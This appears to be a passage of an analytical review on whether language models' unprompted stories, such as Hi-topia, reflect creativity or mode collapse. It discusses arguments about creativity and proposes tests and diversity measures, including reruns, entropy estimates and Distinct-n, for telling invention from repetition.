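The false replies are more story-like than the truthful ones in all three datasets, but this is weaker evidence about models than it appears. People wrote the FaithDial replies, and BEGIN's came partly from people and partly from GPT-2 and other old models. ChatGPT wrote the false replies only in HaluEval, where the gap nearly disappears. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random false reply is more story-like than a random truthful one about 53% of the time in HaluEval, compared with about 65% in FaithDial.

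The FaithDial comparison is also biased, because Sui and colleagues counted every reply without a hallucination label as truthful, including replies labelled generic or uncooperative. A reply such as "I'm not sure about that" contains no false claim and no story, so some of the gap may come from dull replies rather than from invention.

They also report that more story-like replies are more coherent. The association is statistically significant, but almost any association would be with 65,287 replies, and narrativity accounts for very little of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.004). They say they can't claim that narrativity causes coherence, and that nobody has yet tested whether users benefit from story-like falsehoods.

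*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), one of two papers from that year that take up the idea, looks for features of narrative inside models. Its benchmarks include FaithDial, BEGIN and a test of common misconceptions, with elementary science questions as a control. This approach is better in principle, because if researchers can turn such a feature down, they can see whether the model then invents less. But a benchmark that contains replies by people is still awkward to use for studying how models invent.

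*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares scenes in model-written autobiography with independent records of the life they describe, and observes that first-person narrative framing encourages invention. A diary entry needs an incident, and a model that doesn't know what happened on a given day can only finish the entry by making something up. So the story form may produce the falsehoods, rather than a gap in knowledge producing the story. Either would explain the correlation that Sui and colleagues found, but if the story form is the cause, an agent that starts to narrate its situation will probably invent more as it goes on, whatever it knew at the start.

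### The argument for creativity and its objections

With Hi-topia as the example, the case for creativity is short:

1. Hi-topia is original.
2. Hi-topia is an effective reply to someone who only sends "hi".
3. Whatever is original and effective is creative.
4. Therefore, Hi-topia is creative.

The second premise is true when the user is playing but false when the user needs help. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises.

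A commenter on LessWrong questioned how original Mythos Preview's puns are. The three that Anthropic printed are about the cartographer whose marriage had too much projection, a Bayesian who would probably come to the party but would "update me", and a commitment-phobic philosopher who was "Kierke-guarding his options". The commenter pointed out that each pun puts an expert in an everyday situation and ends with something from the expert's field, so the puns might be new, but their structure is rigid. The commenter also allowed that the model can surely do more than these three examples show. The same objection applies to Hi-topia, because the excerpt is a list in which each animal has a name, a species and a line.

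One could reply that human genres have rigid structures too. Limericks and light-bulb jokes consist almost entirely of structure, yet people don't conclude that every limerick after the first was uncreative. In Boden's terms, the later ones explore a style.

That reply works only when the story depends on the part that changes. The cartographer pun depends on the character's job, because "projection" has to mean something in both map-making and marriage, so it wouldn't work with a dentist. But Doug the duck could be Dave the dog, and his number-one single would be just as funny. Mortimer has to be a sloth, or his endless "hhhhhhh..." makes no sense. Hi-topia therefore contains both real inventions and interchangeable details, and NoveltyBench would rightly give no credit for a second village that differed only in the interchangeable details.

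A genre still differs from one model's habit. Thousands of people write limericks, each drawing on a different life, while a single popular model may give millions of users the same kind of joke. This is a good reason to worry about sameness in what people read, but not to think less of any particular joke.

Human writers combine what they have read, and Boden counts combination as a form of creativity, so some critics' objection that a model only recombines its training text is not enough to rule out creativity. A more careful objection is that training a model to predict existing text does little to make it break the rules of that text, so it will combine and explore but rarely change a style. The printed "hi" stories are consistent with this, but so are nearly all human stories, including most good ones. The objection is therefore a reason to expect limited creativity from a model, but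 not to conclude that it has none.

The objection to the third premise is that creating something requires an intention to create it. A spilled tin of paint can leave a new and beautiful pattern, but the tin hasn't been creative. Matthews and Hamilton found words in the models' poems that may be accidents of this kind. Olmo models wrote "unwavsystem", apparently because they produced "system" where "unwav'ring" needed an apostrophe. The word is very probably new, but it is plainly a mistake. GPT-OSS wrote of "a dimened room", and the researchers can't tell whether it misspelled "dimmed" or coined a word. If a human had written the poem, the answer would depend on what the poet meant, but it isn't clear that a model has any such intention.

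A defender can reply that the standard definition of creativity applies to products. Creativity researchers distinguish the product from the person and the process, so Hi-topia could be a creative story even if no creative author wrote it. This reply saves the argument but limits its conclusion to the text, so the claim that Mythos Preview is a creative writer would need further support.

The comparison with paint also overlooks that a model takes its earlier lines into account, while paint doesn't react to the pattern it has made so far. The joke about Mortimer depends on this. An improviser often works the same way, noticing what has worked and building on it without knowing the ending. Whether a model's sensitivity to its own text counts as "intention" is disputed, but it is enough to mean that the joke isn't an accident.

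## How to tell invention from collapse in a particular case

A single transcript can't show whether a model tells everyone much the same story. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that people and models that score texts one at a time can't detect mode collapse either. To detect it, an observer has to run the model again, change something and compare the results. Most of the tests require only the ability to restart a conversation from a chosen message.

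### Running the same opening again

The basic test is to start many fresh conversations with the same model, hidden instructions, sampling settings and user messages, and sort the results into kinds. If the model has collapsed, a few kinds will account for most of the runs; otherwise, new kinds will keep appearing. Counting the runs that contain no story also shows how often the model drifts into fiction.

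*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote from the same point in a very short story by Kafka. A man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions, and in Kafka's version the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's continuations the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. Any one of these endings is sensible, and the repetition is visible only in the whole set.

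They also developed a score for single plot events. They cut a story at several points, have the model write new continuations from each cut, and ask GPT-4 whether each continuation contains a similar event, ignoring names, objects and dates. If pⱼ is the share of continuations from cut j that contain the event, its score is

SG = −(Σ λʲ · log pⱼ) / (Σ λʲ)

where the sums run over the cuts before the event. λ is less than 1, so the earliest cuts count most. An event that appears in half the continuations from every cut scores 0.69, and rarer events score higher. Across 100 stories, events written by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 often recurred in other continuations, while the models rarely reproduced events from the human originals.

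The highest score in the printed example is 13.82, the natural logarithm of a million. The program therefore seems to treat an event that never recurs as a one-in-a-million event, but a few hundred continuations are too few to establish that an event is so rare. The score is more useful for identifying what a model repeats than for measuring how rare anything else is.

Reruns can mislead because a low temperature makes them more alike, as does a chatbot's memory if it carries material from one conversation to the next. An odd prompt also limits what any author would write, so the observer needs stories by people who received the same premise for comparison.

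### Changing the opening

An observer could replace "hi" with "lamp" or the number 7 and send it just as often. If the model builds its stories from what the user supplies, the new word should change the plot as well as the names. If it falls back on a stock story, the same animals will go on the same quest. The same plot with a village called Lamp-topia and a villain called the Unlighter would be a mixed result.

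Changing "hi" to "hello" is probably too small a change to reveal anything. NoveltyBench (Zhang et al.) found that paraphrasing a prompt made replies only slightly more varied, so we would expect most models to produce a similar story after a rewording. But a very different opening may give the model a task, and then it may not produce a story to compare.

### Interrupting the story

The observer can make copies of the conversation and interrupt the story at a different point in each one with a real task, such as adding up three prices, followed by two or three related questions. A model entertaining an idle user should answer and drop the story, while a model in a repetition loop may not answer, or may answer once and then go back to the repeated text.

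This test shows how readily the model leaves the story, but not how much its stories vary between runs. A model could leave the story at once and still tell the same one to every user. Lu and colleagues also found that a practical question tends to bring back the assistant character, so a good answer doesn't show that the model could have left the story without help. If the user goes back to sending "hi", the model may reasonably return to the story.

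### Replacing the story with a summary

A model may continue a serial because it is copying the wording and format of its earlier episodes, or because it is following their plot. To find out which, an observer can replace the first twenty episodes with a hundred-word summary and send another "hi". If the model was mostly copying the format, the emojis and the closing line should disappear, and perhaps the story too. If it was following the plot, the story should continue in different words.

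However, a summary of a story also encourages the model to continue the story. It shortens the conversation too, which could change the reply regardless of the content. The observer should add two comparisons, one with a plain note that the user has said "hi" twenty times, and one with unrelated text as long as the original episodes. A person should write the summary, because a model's summary may contain the same habits as its stories.

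### Asking for different continuations

The observer can also stop the story and ask for five different next episodes. If the model offers five different plots but writes the same one whenever nobody asks for alternatives, it can vary the plot but doesn't do so by default. If all five have the same plot, the model's ability to vary it is probably limited too.

If a model gives five different plots when asked, that is weak evidence that it would give different users different stories, because models avoid repeating themselves within one conversation. Repeating the request in fresh conversations and comparing the lists is more informative, since a model may offer every user the same five plots. These plots are also requested, so they can't show why the model began the original story without being asked.

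### Measuring repetition within the run

Distinct-n is a simple measure of repeated wording, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines as the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences. "Still here still here still here" contains five two-word sequences but only two different ones, so its Distinct-2 is 0.4. As a repetition loop continues, the value falls towards zero. Self-BLEU, which measures the average overlap between pairs of texts, can measure repetition across whole replies, and a higher value means more repetition.

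Longer texts reuse common phrases, so they get lower Distinct-n scores even when nothing is wrong. The observer should compare stretches of equal length or use a version of the measure that corrects for length. A refrain, such as the closing line of the Hi Garden episodes, also lowers the score without making a story degenerate. Counting words can't detect a plot that repeats in different wording.

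### Searching for sources

An observer can search the web, and the training data if it is public, for the story's distinctive names, phrases and plot. A long exact match suggests copying. If only separate parts match, such as a village of animals or a quest against a villain, the model has probably combined familiar elements.

A search that finds no match doesn't show that a story is original. None of GPT-4's continuations resembled Kafka's ending, so a check for copying from Kafka would find nothing in any of them, including the 50 with the second left. A match can also mislead if a model wrote the matching page. Elias Thorne now appears in self-published books, so the observer has to check which text came first.

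### An invented example with twenty casts and one plot

Suppose an observer sends a model the same forty greetings in each of twenty fresh conversations, and the model writes a story every time. No two stories have the same cast. Ten are set in a village, five in a tower and five in a garden. In all twenty, the characters wait for a visitor who never comes and decide that the wait was worthwhile.

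The entropy at each level of description is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where each p is the share of runs of one kind. With twenty casts, each share is 1/20 and the entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

| Level | Kinds in the twenty runs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cast | 20, one run each | 4.32 bits |
| Setting | 10 villages, 5 towers, 5 gardens | 1.50 bits |
| Plot arc | 1 | 0 bits |

The twenty transcripts all have different casts but the same plot. Two people who disagree about whether this model has collapsed may therefore both be right, so anyone making that judgment has to specify the level it applies to, such as cast or plot.

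An observer can also easily get the answer they want by choosing the level of description. Describing every cast as "friendly animals" lowers the entropy of casts to zero, while describing each plot scene by scene raises the entropy of plots to 4.32 bits. The observer should therefore fix the categories before reading the transcripts, have two people sort the stories separately, and apply the same categories to human stories with the same premise. If nearly all the human writers also made their characters wait for a visitor, the single plot would be stronger evidence about the greetings than about the model.

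### Why a few runs understate variety

Both extreme values in the example are less certain than they look. Entropy measured from twenty runs can't exceed 4.32 bits, however many casts the model could produce. If it chose evenly among 1,000 casts, the true entropy would be 9.97 bits, and all twenty runs would still differ about 83% of the time. The measured zero could also be too low. If the model produced a second kind of plot in 10% of runs, the true entropy would be 0.47 bits, but that plot would be missing from a set of twenty runs about 12% of the time.

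Entropy calculated from the observed shares is, on average, too low. If a model produces two plots equally often, the true entropy is 1 bit. Three runs will all have the same plot a quarter of the time, which gives 0 bits, and will otherwise split two to one, which gives 0.92. The average estimate is 0.69 bits. An observer who makes only a few runs is therefore likely to overestimate collapse.

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) describes their solutions. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. This gives 0/20 for the plots and 20/20 for the casts. The estimate for the casts implies that the next one will be new, but not whether the model can produce a few hundred casts or a few million.

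McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use the same idea to estimate the total number of kinds:

S = k · n / (n − f₁)

where k is the number of kinds seen, n the number of runs and f₁ the number of kinds seen once. For the settings this gives 3, but for the casts it divides by zero. In that case they substitute an estimate based on how closely the texts agree in meaning. They tested the method on factual questions, using ten answers to estimate the entropy that 100 would give. On biomedical questions, their correction cut the mean squared error for Gemma 2 9B from 1.64 to 0.78.

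Corrections help, but McCabe and Huang point out that no estimator is unbiased for every distribution, and that the least biased ones tend to vary most from sample to sample. Doing more runs is better when practical. An observer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a kind of story that occurs 5% of the time, and about 300 for one that occurs 1% of the time.

### How well the measures agree with people

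Sorting hundreds of stories by hand is slow, so researchers usually automate it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning rather than wording. A program samples several answers to one question, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and calculates the entropy of the groups. High semantic entropy on a factual question is a warning that the model may be making things up, but in stories it would be a sign of variety.

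The grouping rule suits short answers but not stories, because two long stories almost never imply each other. Every story would form its own group, and the entropy would be at its maximum even for twenty versions of one plot. Stories need a looser rule, such as NoveltyBench's or the question Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, which an observer can make broader or narrower.

Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgments of whether an event recurs correlate well with people's, and that their method's final scores correlate moderately with how surprising people find each event. Zhang and colleagues give two accuracy figures for NoveltyBench's classifier, 79% and 71%, of which 79% is probably right. Both appear with an F1 score of 0.811, a measure that combines false matches and missed ones, and on 100 test pairs 21 errors can produce that score but 29 can't. Even at 79%, the classifier gets about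 one pair in five wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tried standard measures of text overlap and found that these diverged from human judgment.

The automatic measures also give different results from one another. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared scores from a model acting as judge, from numerical representations of meaning, and from shared word sequences. Across 60 experimental conditions, the diversity scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.67. The novelty scores largely matched on which prompts led to novel responses, but much less on which of ten responses to the same prompt was the most novel. Such measures are therefore more reliable for comparing prompts or models than for judging a single transcript.

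Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated each set of five stories for quality and variety. They rated one method lower for variety, relative to the others, than the automatic measure did. The paper suggests that people hesitate to call a set varied when its stories are poor. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people confuse quality with variety. The reverse error seems just as likely for the "hi" stories, where charming details could make a repetitive set look varied.

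A surprising text can also mislead an automatic measure of variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tests a measure based on how surprising each text is to a model that has already seen the others. On sets that people had labelled as varied or not, it was 3.7% to 21.0% less accurate than a standard comparison of meanings. One collection had a built-in problem, because its low-variety sets were paraphrases of dramatic endings, which were harder for the model to predict than the typical endings in the varied sets. Twenty versions of Hi-topia could mislead the measure in the same way.

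People and model judges agree most on the coarser question of which set of replies is more varied. In a small study in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people and a model judge compared four replies from one model with four from another, and agreed with each other on most prompts. But the more varied set can still be badly collapsed.

### Applying the tests to three cases

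The "hi" stories, Gemini 2.0 Flash's narration of its failing business and the bliss pattern have all had some form of the first test. The other tests are mostly missing from the main published accounts.

| Test | "Hi" stories | Gemini's narration | Bliss pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same opening again | Many runs, no counts | Five runs, one described as a story | 200 runs per model |
| Changed opening | None reported | None reported | Reworded instructions and some assigned tasks |
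| Real task | None reported | Only what the simulation supplied | None reported |
| Summary | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Different continuations | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Repetition | Described, not measured | Not measured | Emoji counts and types of ending |
| Sources | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The "hi" stories look like a milder version of the invented example: the casts vary, but the conversations follow a fairly consistent course. It is unknown whether the plots repeat, since finding out would require counting them across runs. The most useful missing test is to replace "hi" with another word and run each opening a few hundred times. Interrupting the story would also be an easy test, since the model often told users it would be glad to answer anything else.

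Gemini's narration isn't enough evidence to judge whether the model collapsed. Even if it occurred in exactly one of the five runs, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%. In this run, the story was not a closed loop, because the model took in the date of an email and went back to work. The missing test is to restart the model repeatedly from just before the narration, sometimes with message 970 removed. In that message, the model offered to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. Thirty-two messages later it was writing something very like one, so its own offer may have suggested the story. We can't tell from the record, partly because Backlund and Petersson let the model see only its last 30,000 tokens, and the offer may no longer have been among them.

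The bliss pattern, a pattern of conversation rather than a story, has the best evidence, because models reached it from both open-ended instructions and assigned tasks. Ko and Geiping describe its endpoint as extreme compression of vocabulary, which also suggests a repetition loop. The evidence doesn't include an interruption late in the conversation. If one practical question ended the pattern for good, the pattern would be a much weaker attractor than if the two models answered and then went back to their symbols.

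### When one run changes from invention to a loop

A single run may include both invention and collapse. Anthropic reports that in some self-conversations the models began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together. Within a few turns that structure faded, and the models either signalled that they wanted to stop or drifted into repetitive loops. The "hi" conversations had a much longer inventive stage before their replies shrank. Gemini's run went roughly the other way, from a long stretch without useful replies to a story and then back to work.

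An average over the whole transcript can hide a change from invention to collapse. Suppose a serial has sixty replies of a hundred words each, followed by forty replies of the same single emoji. The emojis make up 40% of the replies but less than 1% of the text, so they would barely change the transcript's Distinct-2 score (the share of two-word sequences that are distinct). An observer should therefore measure repetition reply by reply and note when the last new plot event occurs. In this example, those measurements would show a story up to the sixtieth reply and a loop from the sixty-first.
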